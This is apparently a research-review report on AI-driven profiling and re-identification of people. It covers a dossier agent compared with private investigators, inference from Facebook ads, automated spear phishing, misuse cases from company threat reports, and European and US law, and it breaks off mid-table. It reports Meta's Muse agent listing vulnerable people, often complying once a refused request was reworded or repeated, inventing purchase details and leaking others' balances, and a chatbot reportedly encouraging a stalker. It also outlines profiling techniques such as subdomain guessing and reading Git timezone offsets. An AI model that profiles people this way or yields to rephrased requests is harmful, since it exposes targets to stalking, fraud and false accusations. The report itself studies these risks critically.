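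The researchers then found seven rulings that they could re-identify themselves by combining newspaper reports. They collected about 100 articles on each case, mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones, and let the models search them all. GPT-4 now identified 5 of the 7 people, though it gave the full name for only one. So the rulings did contain enough clues, and the models had lacked the news reports to match them with. But the search was easy because the researchers had already gathered the right articles.

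Later work on European Court of Human Rights judgments found the same dependence on outside information. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a small open model fill in the masked details of 127 judgments. It recovered between 5% and 8% of the direct identifiers, such as names, when given summaries and reports of the kind available on the web, and up to 81.5% when given the original judgments. In their earlier paper, *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025), exact recovery of people's names rose from 0.2% with no documents to 83.5% with the originals. An attacker who holds the originals already has the names, so the high figures mainly show that the model can find the right document.

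These results are compatible with the ones from Hacker News, because the programmers had left a second, named record of their careers on LinkedIn, while most people in a court case have no public page that repeats the facts of the dispute. The exceptions are cases that newspapers covered, and for those the Swiss result is out of date. Its models date from 2023 and couldn't search the web. The European tests used a fixed set of documents and a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An agent like the one that found the Hacker News users could search for the newspaper articles itself, but none of these studies tried one on a court ruling.

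## Studies in which the people profiled check the results

An outsider can check a guess about someone's employer on LinkedIn, but not one about an affair or an unlisted home address. The person profiled can check any of these in seconds, which is the main reason to study volunteers who have agreed to be profiled. In the Reddit studies, labellers and models could make the same wrong inference without anyone noticing, and for the Anthropic interviews nobody could fully confirm the names. Volunteers can settle both doubts. They can also say which true findings surprised them, and which would hurt them if an employer or former partner found out.

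Volunteers who check their own profiles may deny something true because it is embarrassing, or may be wrong about a relative. They can also consent only for themselves, but a report on one person is bound to cover parents, partners and friends who never agreed to be profiled.

### An agent that writes dossiers

The study that goes furthest in this direction appeared on 1 December 2026. Paleka and colleagues built an agent that investigates one person and writes a dossier, a long report assembled from many sources. It starts from a name and enough extra information to tell the person apart from others with the same name, according to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab. The agent searches, forms hypotheses and tests them against other sources. It can use sources that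 anyone can query, though some cost money and some hold stolen data. These include social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, among them services that search old data leaks, but not closed government or company systems.

The agent also uses methods other than web search, such as guessing subdomains. Someone who owns a web domain may keep family photos at an address such as photos.example.org, which search engines usually miss because no page links to it. The agent can try likely names until one works.

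Another method uses Git, the program most software developers use to track changes to their code. Git records each saved change, or commit, with the time on the developer's computer and its offset from universal time. If the offset changes for two weeks and then changes back, the developer was probably travelling. About two dozen time zones are in common use, so one offset gives fewer than 5 bits of information on average. But a change in the offset can date a trip to the day, which makes the trip easy to match with a conference programme or a friend's holiday pictures.

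In one dossier, the agent pieced together the timelines of two relationships and showed that they overlapped. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the volunteer confirmed the affair and had thought it was well hidden. Another volunteer was sure that their home address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have deduced it. That may be right, but the volunteer can confirm only that the address is correct, not how the agent got it. A register or leaked customer list could contain it without their knowledge.

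The agent also connected long-standing pseudonymous accounts with their owners. Volunteers who confirm a hidden account provide ground truth without the bias of the Hacker News experiment, whose targets had all linked their accounts openly. Paleka and colleagues write that the agent "occasionally" recovers evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses, so these cases are not typical. The team has kept the agent's implementation private to prevent misuse, so other researchers cannot rerun the study.

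### The contest with private investigators

Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, and gave them and the agent the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and places of residence. The investigators got 55% right, spending about four hours and costing an average of $284 per volunteer. The agent reached the same score for $16 per volunteer. With an average budget of $70 per volunteer, it got 78% right.

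Antipov reports that the investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. The 55% is therefore the score of a professional using software of their choice, and an investigator without AI might have done worse. In other ways the task was harder than a normal job, because the investigators could not interview anyone, visit an address or consult records that exist only offline. A neighbour, for example, may be able to answer a question about a divorce when online searches cannot. The result applies only to what a professional finds in an afternoon of online research.

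The agent's main advantage over the investigators was that it found much of the same information for $16 instead of $284. Its score of 78% is about 69 of the 88 questions, and it found answers to 15 that none of the investigators could answer. If all 15 are among the 69, at least one investigator also answered each of the other 54, so a professional with four hours could have found nearly four-fifths of what the agent did. The remaining fifth, which no investigator found, is still worrying.

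Seven subjects is a very small number, and having 88 questions helps less than it seems to. Questions about one person tend to succeed or fail together, because a single wedding website may answer five of them. A standard correction estimates how many independent questions the 88 are worth:

effective number = 88 / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of questions per person, 12.6 on average, and r measures how similar the results for one person are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.2, an invented but plausible value, the 88 questions carry as much information as 27 independent ones. The agent's 78% could then be off by about 16 points either way. Its 23-point lead over the investigators is somewhat more certain than this suggests, because both sides worked on the same questions, so a person who was unusually easy to profile helped both.

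The score also doesn't show whether the agent's other 22% were blanks or confident mistakes. The difference matters to anyone who acts on the answers, and even more to the person the answers describe.

### How the volunteers judged their dossiers

The second part of the study had no fixed questions. The agent profiled about 140 people, and 89 of them read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. Volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. The rating is an overall impression, so it doesn't mean that 82% of the statements were true.

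According to Antipov, about 80% of the volunteers saw at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find. 爱范儿 instead describes these volunteers as shocked by at least one finding. Both press accounts give 11 as the median number of surprising findings per person. They also report that 27% of the volunteers thought the information could do serious harm, which 爱范儿 specifies as harm to themselves or people close to them.

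The 51 people who didn't complete the questionnaire could change these shares a good deal. If none of them would have reported an impressive finding, as 80% of respondents did, the share among everyone profiled would be 51%. If all of them would have, it would be 87%. Reading 12,800 words takes about an hour, so people with dull dossiers may have been more likely to give up. People with upsetting ones may have stopped too.

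Ratings of surprise also depend on what the reader expected. Someone who has never searched for their own name may be surprised by an old race result that any acquaintance could easily find, while a privacy researcher may not be surprised by something much more sensitive. The harm rating is probably more useful, because people know their own circumstances and who might want to use a fact against them. But they have to imagine the misuse, and the 27% figure comes from only about 24 people.

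Volunteers estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. At the investigators' rate, 30 hours would cost $2,160, about 22 times as much as the agent. This is close to the contest's ratio of 18, but it is much weaker evidence because it multiplies a real hourly rate by a guess. Most people have never investigated anyone, and the dossier's length may have influenced their estimates. A person who writes 500 words an hour would need about 26 hours just to write 12,800 words, though a blackmailer would need only the paragraph about the affair.

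Some of the volunteers had probably left far more online than most people do, since only people who publish code have public Git commits and few people own a web domain. The agent would presumably find less about a retired bus driver who has never had a website. It might also make more mistakes, because it would have fewer facts to distinguish the driver from namesakes. But people with a serious secret have good reason not to volunteer, so the dossiers may understate how often there is something damaging to find.

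The volunteers were also asked in the questionnaire whether AI assistants should help people build such profiles. According to 爱范儿, 42% said that assistants should usually refuse, 14% said that they should usually help, and 44% chose neither. These figures don't measure public opinion, because the volunteers were comfortable enough with the idea to sign up and had just read a long report about themselves. Their hesitation is understandable, since a stalker, a journalist or someone looking for a lost relative could all use the same search.

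### The errors

Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossier. This is consistent with a score of 8.2 because the dossiers are long, and even an agent that is right about almost everything will make a mistake in nearly every long dossier. A closer analysis of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% were impossible to settle. If 3% of statements are false and errors are independent, the chance that a dossier with n statements contains no error is 0.97 to the power of n, which is about 3% for 115 statements.

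A low error rate can still do damage. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements that volunteers rated could cause substantial harm. If a dossier contained 400 statements (an invented figure, equal to one for every 32 words), 12 would be false on average, and one or two of those could do substantial harm. If it contained only 115, there would be about one such falsehood for every two dossiers. These estimates are rough because they combine the errors in the 20 dossiers with the errors that volunteers noticed and rated. But even at the lower estimate, profiling 10,000 people would produce thousands of potentially harmful falsehoods, in reports that are about 97% correct.

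In one dossier, the agent mistook a family's cat for the volunteer's sister because the family had made the cat a Facebook page. Another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer thought such a charge could end someone's career. This kind of error is worse, partly because it is a judgement. A reader can check whether a sister exists, but a suspicion of dishonesty is hard to disprove, and people easily remember it.

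The agent compares sources well enough to detect most of the false details that one volunteer planted online as a test. It evidently does worse when a source is genuine but easy to misinterpret, as with the cat's page.

The effect of an error also depends on who uses the dossier. A fraudster who gets a sister's name wrong loses one victim and tries another. A landlord or employer who reads a false accusation may turn someone down without explaining why, leaving that person no chance to correct it. The volunteers could spot mistakes because they knew the truth about themselves, but an ordinary reader of such a dossier does not.

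### Five minutes on an invented social network

In *The Neighborhood*, presented at the social media conference ICWSM in 2026, Yu, Símon and Wilson profiled 218 people from their first few minutes of activity on a site. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and told them they would be trying out a new social network. Language models had written the other users' profiles and posts, and replied when a participant posted.

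Participants created a profile and used the site for at least five minutes. The researchers waited until then to explain that a model could infer things about them from their activity, and to ask permission to show them the inferences. Of the 262 participants, 44 declined. GPT-4o received the other participants' profiles, posts, comments, follows and likes, and guessed their gender, age, region of the United States and other traits. These participants then rated the guesses.

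The researchers also compared the guesses with the details participants had given Prolific. The guesses about gender were right for 78% of participants, well above the 52% from always answering "male". The guesses about age were right for 43%, which may be no better than a constant guess, depending on which age bands the researchers used. In a preliminary test, they used wide bands, one of which ran from 27 to 45. If they kept those bands, always choosing that one would have been right for about half the participants. If they used the ten-year groups in which they describe their sample, always choosing 25 to 34 would have been right for 37%.

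Some of the guesses relied more on reading stated facts than on inference. Participants rated the guesses about region higher than those about age, but some had typed their region into their profile. The prompt also included the display name, and a first name often reveals someone's gender. Other participants had deliberately entered false details and were unsurprised when the model got them wrong. Those wrong guesses count as model errors, even though they show that the participants succeeded in misleading it.

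Yu and colleagues report that more activity led to more accurate guesses. The relationship is extremely weak, with a rank correlation of 0.093, where 1 is perfect. They give a p-value of 0.0064, so a correlation this strong would rarely arise by chance. That value fits a calculation that treats all of the roughly 870 ratings, four from each of the 218 people, as independent. But one person's four ratings are not independent, since a generous rater is probably generous every time. Counting each person once would give a p-value of about 0.17, which is too high to be evidence of a relationship. The correct value lies between the two.

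They also conclude that likes and follows improve a model's guesses, because GPT-4o did better here than on the Reddit posts in their preliminary test. This evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, because the improvement was only two percentage points for each attribute, the preliminary test covered only 100 posts, and the participants' profiles supplied extra information that a Reddit post lacks.

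The study is more useful as evidence of how people react. A majority had described themselves as "very protective" of their personal information, and some were "freaked out" by what the model got right. Afterwards, 57% expected to think more carefully about what they do online. It is unknown whether they did, and people who have just been shown a danger are likely to say they will be more careful.

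### People who post nothing

People who never post still see adverts, which platforms choose partly from what they know about them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could infer facts about people from the adverts they were shown. The data came from Australian volunteers who had installed a browser plugin that recorded the adverts in their Facebook feeds, and who had answered a questionnaire about themselves. The questionnaire gave the study reliable answers to check the model's inferences against, but the volunteers did not judge the results, so there is no evidence on whether they found the inferences surprising or harmful.

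The researchers used 435,314 advert views from 891 people and split each person's browsing into sessions wherever there was a gap of more than 389 seconds. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, described each advert in words. It then used the descriptions from each session to guess six attributes of the person, and summarised its reasoning. Finally, it combined each person's session summaries into one profile.

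Chen and colleagues compared the model with a program that always gives the most common answer in Australia. The last column below adds a stricter comparison, with a program that always gives the most common answer among the volunteers. This comparison is calculated from the paper's description of the volunteers.

| Attribute | Model | Always the most common answer in Australia | Always the most common answer among the volunteers |
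| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Age (7 bands) | 41.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Education (3 levels) | 44.9% | 21.8% | 42.0% |
| Employment (3 types) | 62.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Party preference (5 options) | 39.9% | 3.1% | 37.1% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.1% | 9.3% | 16.5% |

The model's lead in predicting party preference depends largely on the choice of comparison. The model scored 40% and the comparison program 3%, but that program always answers "Liberal (National Coalition)", which only 28 of the 891 volunteers chose. Most supported Labor or the Greens, and a program that always answered "Labor" would score 37%. With a similar change of comparison, the model's lead on education falls from 23 points to 3. On income, the model does worse than a constant guess.

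The stricter comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because it had no information about how unusual the volunteers were. An attacker might not have that information either. Accuracy also hides some of what the model inferred, because always answering "Labor" never identifies a supporter of any other party. Macro F1, a score that weights every possible answer equally, is 23.9% for the model's guesses about party and would be about 11% for always answering "Labor". So the adverts carry some information about politics, but too little to say with any confidence how a particular person votes.

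The model did much better on age and gender. For age, it was right twice as often as it would have been by always guessing the same band, and its guesses were off by less than one band on average. This is good evidence that people can reveal roughly how old they are without writing anything.

Chen and colleagues also claim that a single session is enough for useful profiling, but their evidence for this is thin. Over all 63,864 sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right 59% of the time. Stronger models did better on a sample of 100 sessions, where GPT-5 scored 76% and six human judges averaged 74%. For party preference, the best model scored 32% and the judges 25%. Guessing "Labor" every time would have beaten both if the sample matched the volunteers as intended. The comparison with the judges is also not exact, because they looked at the pictures of the adverts while the models read prepared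 descriptions. The model was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than the judges, but this matters only for the attributes it can infer.

Such an attack would likely come through a browser extension, such as an ad blocker or coupon finder, that already has permission to read every page. The user would notice nothing. The volunteers in this study used Facebook on a desktop computer with a plugin, so the results may not apply to phones or other platforms.

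### From a profile to a click

Ratings of harm depend on what volunteers imagine someone might do with a profile. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured what people did when they received a message based on their profile. Spear phishing means sending a deceptive email tailored to its recipient, usually to get them to open a link. The researchers built a tool that looked up each participant in public sources and then wrote the email. The background research met their definition of comprehensive and accurate in 88% of cases.

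Of the people who got a control email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who got an email written by human experts and 54% of those who got a fully automated one. In a fourth group, a person could correct the tool's research or wording before the email went out, and 56% clicked. This human help raised the click rate by only two percentage points over full automation, and it is the expensive part of sending a thousand such emails.

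These results fit the contest in which the agent matched professional investigators at a much lower cost. They also show that a profile needs little information to be useful to a criminal. The tool used models from 2024 or earlier and did not need to uncover secrets, because an email can sound credible if it mentions the right employer and a recent project. The 3% of false statements in a dossier would therefore hardly hinder a phisher.

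The experiment does not show how much of the jump from 12% to 54% came from the background research. A tailored email differs from a control email in wording and pretext as well as facts. Testing the research alone would require two equally well-written emails, only one of which used the profile. A click is also an early step in a fraud, and some of the people who clicked would have become suspicious when they had to enter a password on the next page.

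## Use, misuse and legal limits outside the laboratory

Evidence about the use of language models to profile people in ordinary life comes from journalists' tests of products, leaked instructions, AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned, and a few court cases. It shows that such profiling happens but gives little idea of how often, because nobody can count cases the way the phishing researchers counted clicks on emails they had sent themselves.

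### Photo games with o3

OpenAI released its o3 model on 16 April 2025. Almost immediately, people began uploading menus, shopfronts and selfies to ChatGPT and asking it to play GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess a location from street-level pictures. The technology site TechCrunch reported the trend the next day and noted that nothing obvious stopped a user from doing the same with a screenshot of a stranger's Instagram story. In TechCrunch's tests, o3 identified a Brooklyn speakeasy from a picture of a purple rhino head on the wall of a dim bar. The ability was less new than the publicity suggested, since the older GPT-4o matched o3's correct answers more often than not.

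OpenAI replied that identifying where pictures were taken was useful for accessibility, research and emergency response. It said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and that it monitored for abuse. However, o3 usually gave a location for Luo and colleagues' photos of people and homes.

*Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International with researchers from three universities, lists ways that inferring where a photo was taken could hurt people. They include covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's identity or address against their will). The report also warns that platforms could work out where their users' photos were taken and make money from that information. It recommends harmonised approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance, and identifies gaps in accountability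 when a general-purpose model reveals a location. It also acknowledges that investigative journalists have good uses for the same ability.

### Muse

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can browse, send emails and make purchases. By mid-November people had downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). In its launch statement, Meta (2026) calls Muse private and secure. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer, a second agent called Sentinel checks whatever leaves it, and users can disconnect services or tell Muse to forget things. These protections are for the person who installed Muse, and the statement lists none for the people whom that person asks about.

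Antipov recounts that journalists at Hunterbrook, an American investigative outlet, spent two days asking Muse to find undocumented immigrants, transgender schoolteachers, poll workers, Iranian dissidents, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request. It searched posts, comments, profile descriptions, and current and former usernames on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and sometimes added a full name or an employer from the web. It linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner and matched a private Instagram profile to a real person through the username. It sometimes refused, but often answered when the journalists slightly reworded the request or just repeated it.

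In most of the experiments described so far, the model starts with a person and infers facts about them. Here the user starts with a fact and asks for people who match it, which suits anyone who wants to select victims. Someone looking for a dissident to harass doesn't need a search that finds most dissidents, because the ten most exposed are enough. Muse also has an advantage over other assistants in this kind of search, since Meta offers outsiders no general way to search Facebook and Instagram posts.

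Antipov reports no error rate, and one would be hard to calculate for most of these groups because nobody can easily check, for example, whether an account belongs to an undocumented immigrant. If 10 people on a list of 100 are wrongly identified, those ten face suspicion over something untrue. Hunterbrook's sister company invests based on its reporting, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. Meta's terms forbid using its AI to violate privacy or conduct surveillance, but such a rule does little unless Meta enforces it in the product.

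Muse also builds profiles that nobody asked for. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports, based on internal instructions, that Muse maps users' contacts, including people who don't use it, and shares anonymised insights across its system. WIRED obtained similar instructions from Karan Joshi, a safety researcher who extracted them from the product. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises WIRED's findings, reports that the instructions call for a "page for every person in the user's life", updated about once an hour. According to Antipov, a page can record where someone lives and works, a recent quarrel, a shared trip and how close the person is to the user. The instructions do tell Muse to rely on evidence and not to fill gaps with guesses.

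An assistant's notes about a user's friends can have an innocent purpose. An assistant that sends dinner invitations is more useful if it remembers who is vegetarian, and people have long kept notes in their address books. But a friend can't see, correct or delete the page about them, and combining many users' pages about the same friend would create a dossier. The reports do not establish that Meta combines pages this way.

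According to Reuters, Meta employees complained internally that Muse had sent them messages apparently meant for others, including bank balances that weren't theirs. One feared that it was passing on somebody else's account details. Muse had also made up information about purchases, so the balances may have been invented. If the balances were real, Muse leaked private data, which isn't evidence that it can infer such data. A leak would still do more damage in a system that also holds profiles of everyone's friends.

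### Misuse on record

Home addresses need little inference, because data brokers already sell them. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, describes a case where xAI's chatbot Grok apparently gave out people's addresses by drawing on brokers' data. When an EPIC author asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, all four declined, at least at first. This was an easy test, because the author named nobody and gave no reason for asking.

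Companies' threat reports contain a few cases closer to the subject:

- In February 2025 OpenAI said that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to help write code and sales material for a tool to monitor social media for protests against the Chinese government. The tool itself seems to have run on other companies' models.
- In August 2025 Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal who had used Claude to sort through browsing records stolen by malware and write behavioural profiles of the victims. Another criminal, who extorted at least 17 organisations, had Claude read their stolen financial files to work out how much to demand.
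- In October 2025 OpenAI reported that suspected Chinese government users had asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia and the funders of an X account critical of Beijing. According to OpenAI, the model returned only public information.

OpenAI's assurance in the October case is less comforting than it sounds, since aggregation harm can arise from public information alone.

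Court cases show models in other roles. In a 2025 Massachusetts case, a man who agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking had given his victim's address to chatbots he set up to impersonate her and invite strangers to her home. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged a man with stalking more than ten women. According to the indictment, ChatGPT encouraged him. He apparently met the women in person, often at gyms. Neither case involves a model working out who or where someone was from scattered posts. The Anthropic case about browsing records comes closest, but that data was stolen.

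### Why the known cases are too few

The scarcity of court cases, despite what the experiments show models can do, could mean that criminals rarely use models in this way, perhaps because cruder methods work well enough. But we would see few cases even if the practice were common. Stalkers don't explain how they found an address, and victims may blame a friend, a data leak or their own carelessness. The police have little reason to examine a stalker's chat history once they can prove the stalking.

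The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of victims realise somebody has profiled them, 25% of those report it, and investigators trace 5% of the reports to a language model. Only one in every 400 real cases would then be recorded. The true proportion could be much higher or lower, and nobody has the data to estimate it.

AI companies also see only part of the problem. OpenAI can read requests to ChatGPT and Anthropic can read requests to Claude, but neither can see what someone does with a competitor's model or with an open-weight model on their own computer. An attacker can also use one model to summarise posts and another to search for the name, so that each request looks like ordinary research. Companies choose which cases to publish, and a foreign intelligence operation is more newsworthy than a search by a jealous former partner.

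The published cases also overcount harm somewhat, because the press covers cases in which a chatbot played only a minor part, as the two court cases illustrate. The undercount is probably much larger, but we can't use the published cases to calculate a rate of harm or to show that it is rising.

### Governments and the meaning of mass surveillance

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the US military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement on 26 February that the law had not kept up with AI. US agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine these individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life,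 automatically and on a vast scale.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal. It also said that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

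Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly talking about different things. If mass surveillance means tapping phones without a warrant, the law already forbids it, and Anthropic's exception would not restrict the Pentagon any further. If it also means buying location records and having a model combine them with public posts, much of it may be lawful and therefore permitted under a contract for all lawful uses. OpenAI soon amended its own Pentagon agreement to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, expressly including the use of commercially acquired data. The Pentagon's argument about authority still has merit, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. It would be stronger if legislators had settled what agencies may do with purchased data.

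A smaller dispute concerns social media monitoring by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. ICE says it is looking for threats to its agents, while critics see an attack on free speech (Hindustan Times, *How ICE Is Weaponizing Social Media Against Its Critics*, 2026). *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) describes a leaked memo in which an official assures staff that a new AI service will protect them. Some people fear that the agency could use the service to find whistleblowers. The fear is reasonable, because tracing an account that exposed an agent is much the same task as tracing an employee who leaked a memo.

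### European law on inferred facts

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In a 2017 case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. A model's guess about a named person's income is therefore personal data, even if the guess is wrong.

Stricter rules apply to special categories, which include health, sexual orientation, religion, ethnicity and political opinions, but not income or most location data. Three rulings have brought inferences within these rules:

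- In 2022 the court considered a Lithuanian law under which officials' declarations of interests, with the names of their partners, appeared online. It held that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation by deduction, and that this is enough.
- In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it.
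- In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the customer is the one who will take them.

The court has not said how probable an inference must be. If any probability were enough, most surnames would count as data about ethnicity.

The GDPR has no general exemption for public sources. Anyone who collects public posts still needs a legal basis and usually has to inform the people concerned. The GDPR allows the use of special-category data that a person has "manifestly made" public, but the 2023 ruling requires that the person deliberately chose to show the information to everyone. Someone who publicly mentions fatigue, a clinic and a new diet has chosen to publish those remarks, but arguably not the diagnosis a model infers from them. Several regulators have rejected the argument that anyone may freely use public data. In 2024, the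 Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from photos on the web. Clearview maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it.

Language models also affect which data the law covers. A person counts as identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them, taking into account cost, time and available technology. In September 2025 the court confirmed that the same pseudonymised data can be personal for one holder and not for another. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this test into the GDPR. If an agent can identify a pseudonymous writer for a few dollars, as in the Hacker News experiment, data that was anonymous when a company released it may become personal data without anyone altering it.

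EU law leaves two gaps. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so it may not cover someone who privately looks up an ex, although it still covers the company that supplies the tool. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's politics or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as faces, but the ban doesn't cover the same inference from written posts.

### What American law leaves open

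The United States has no general federal privacy law, and most state privacy laws exempt publicly available information. California's law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that consumers can demand to see such inferences even if the business drew them from public records. That opinion doesn't bind courts, and consumers have to know that a business holds a profile before they can ask for it.

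Legal limits on the government are also incomplete. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location history from the phone company. It did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker, which is the gap Amodei's statement describes.

A multi-state inquiry into Muse, Meta's AI agent, may test how far existing state law reaches. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced it on 23 November 2026. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), his office has demanded Meta's documents on how it uses Muse data, on use by minors, and on the pages about people in users' lives. Knudsen is investigating whether Meta left Muse unsafe or insecure, and whether that breached the state's consumer protection laws. Those laws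 fit a user who received a stranger's bank balance better than a non-user who has a page in a friend's assistant but never bought or installed anything. Meta has 30 days to respond, and Knudsen has not yet decided whether to sue.

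## Measuring uplift and setting a threshold

People could investigate each other long before language models existed, so what matters for safety is how much a model adds. Researchers call this uplift: how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the best tools otherwise available. They can measure it by fixing the attacker's budget and comparing success, or by fixing success and comparing cost:

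success uplift = S_model(c) − S_other(c)

cost uplift = C_other(s) / C_model(s)

S(c) is the share of questions an attacker can answer correctly with a budget of c, and C(s) is the smallest budget needed to reach a score of s.

The contest between private investigators and the agent that Paleka and colleagues built gives figures for both cost uplift and success uplift. The investigators scored 55% for $284, and the agent reached the same score for $16, so the cost uplift at that score is about 18. The agent scored 78% for $70, so the success uplift for a budget of $284 is at least 23 percentage points, assuming that the agent would not have done worse with more money.

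The same result looks moderate when expressed as a 23-point lead and very large when expressed as an 18-fold difference in cost. This is because extra points are expensive, and the agent had to spend more than four times as much to get from 55% to 78%. Nobody can calculate the cost uplift at 78%, because the investigators never reached that score in their four hours.

### The baseline decides the answer

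Both formulas compare the model with a baseline, and the choice of baseline often affects the result more than the model does. The table applies several baselines to results from earlier sections.

| Baseline | Task | Apparent uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional investigators | Intrusive questions about volunteers | 18 times cheaper at 55% correct |
| Netflix-style matching | Linking LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 99% precision | Recall of 45.1% instead of 0.1% |
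| The same system without its reasoning stage | The same | Recall of 45.1% instead of 4.4% |
| Emails by human experts | Getting people to click a phishing link | None in success (54% for both) |
| Google Lens | Locating Bellingcat's holiday photos | None for most models |
| The previous model (GPT-4) | Inferring attributes in SynthPAI with GPT-5 and one prompt | 0.4 to 4.5 points |

Data brokers already sell home addresses in the United States cheaply, so a model adds almost nothing over that baseline. No broker sells the answer to whether two of a person's relationships overlapped, so the natural baseline there is an investigator. A single uplift figure for "profiling" would average over these very different cases.

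Older tools can also identify faces cheaply. A researcher who helped identify over 400 people in the Epstein files told Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that processing 25,000 images had cost about $200 in computing, or about 50 cents per person identified. One face-search service cost $30 a month and another $50 for two months. By far the largest input was the researcher's own time, which is the part an agent can replace.

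Older investigation software also left most of the work to people. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues describe three common tools. SpiderFoot collects material from many public sources, Maltego draws the links between people and organisations, and Sublist3r lists a website's subdomains. An investigator could therefore look for hidden subdomains, as Paleka and colleagues' agent did, without a language model. But someone still had to work out which records belonged to the same person, settle contradictions and write the report. Lin and colleagues' system automates these steps, but they tested it only on members of their own team, so the test is a demonstration and doesn't measure uplift.

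The baseline also changes. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (2026) that Clearview, the face-recognition company, is testing a tool that takes a face and returns possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates. If commercial tools like this count among the "tools otherwise available", the measured uplift of the next chatbot will shrink even though people are more exposed. Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide growing exposure. If five releases in a row each halve the cost of an investigation, no single release looks alarming, but together they cut the cost by a factor of 32.

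The remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company considers a model dangerous, compares models with the tools available in 2021. For profiling, the baseline would be an investigator with search engines, data brokers and face search but no chatbot. The investigators in the contest were allowed to use AI services, so 18 probably underestimates the uplift over the 2021 baseline.

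### Why weapons thresholds fit badly

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's "High" level depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. This test makes sense for nerve gas, because few people know how to make it and nobody can just hire an expert to do it, but it is a poor test for profiling, because anyone with $284 could already hire someone competent.

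People can also do most of what the models do. One of the surprising home addresses in Paleka and colleagues' study came from a family's email domain, which consisted of the initials of the street name and the house number. Any alert investigator could have spotted that. Lermen and colleagues say their own attack also uses signals that a skilled investigator would recognise, and that it mainly changes the cost. Lin and colleagues likewise see the main risk in cheaply combining scattered public facts, more than in discovering secrets.

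This argument can go too far. The agent answered 15 of the 88 questions that none of the investigators could, and doing the same work on a very large scale can amount to a new ability in practice. Investigating a city of a million people for four hours each would take 4 million hours, or 2,000 investigators working for a year. At $16 a person, the agent would do it for $16 million, which many governments could afford. Investigators can also refuse a job or go to the police, and a project involving 2,000 of them would probably not stay secret.

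OpenAI's threshold for hacking fits profiling better. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, even if skilled hackers could already carry out each attack. Under OpenAI's general test for choosing which risks to track, an outcome counts as "net new" if nobody could previously achieve it at that scale or for that cost. OpenAI's framework therefore already contains the concepts needed for a profiling threshold.

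### What $100,000 buys

Suppose an attacker has $100,000 to spend.

| Type of work | By people | By the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
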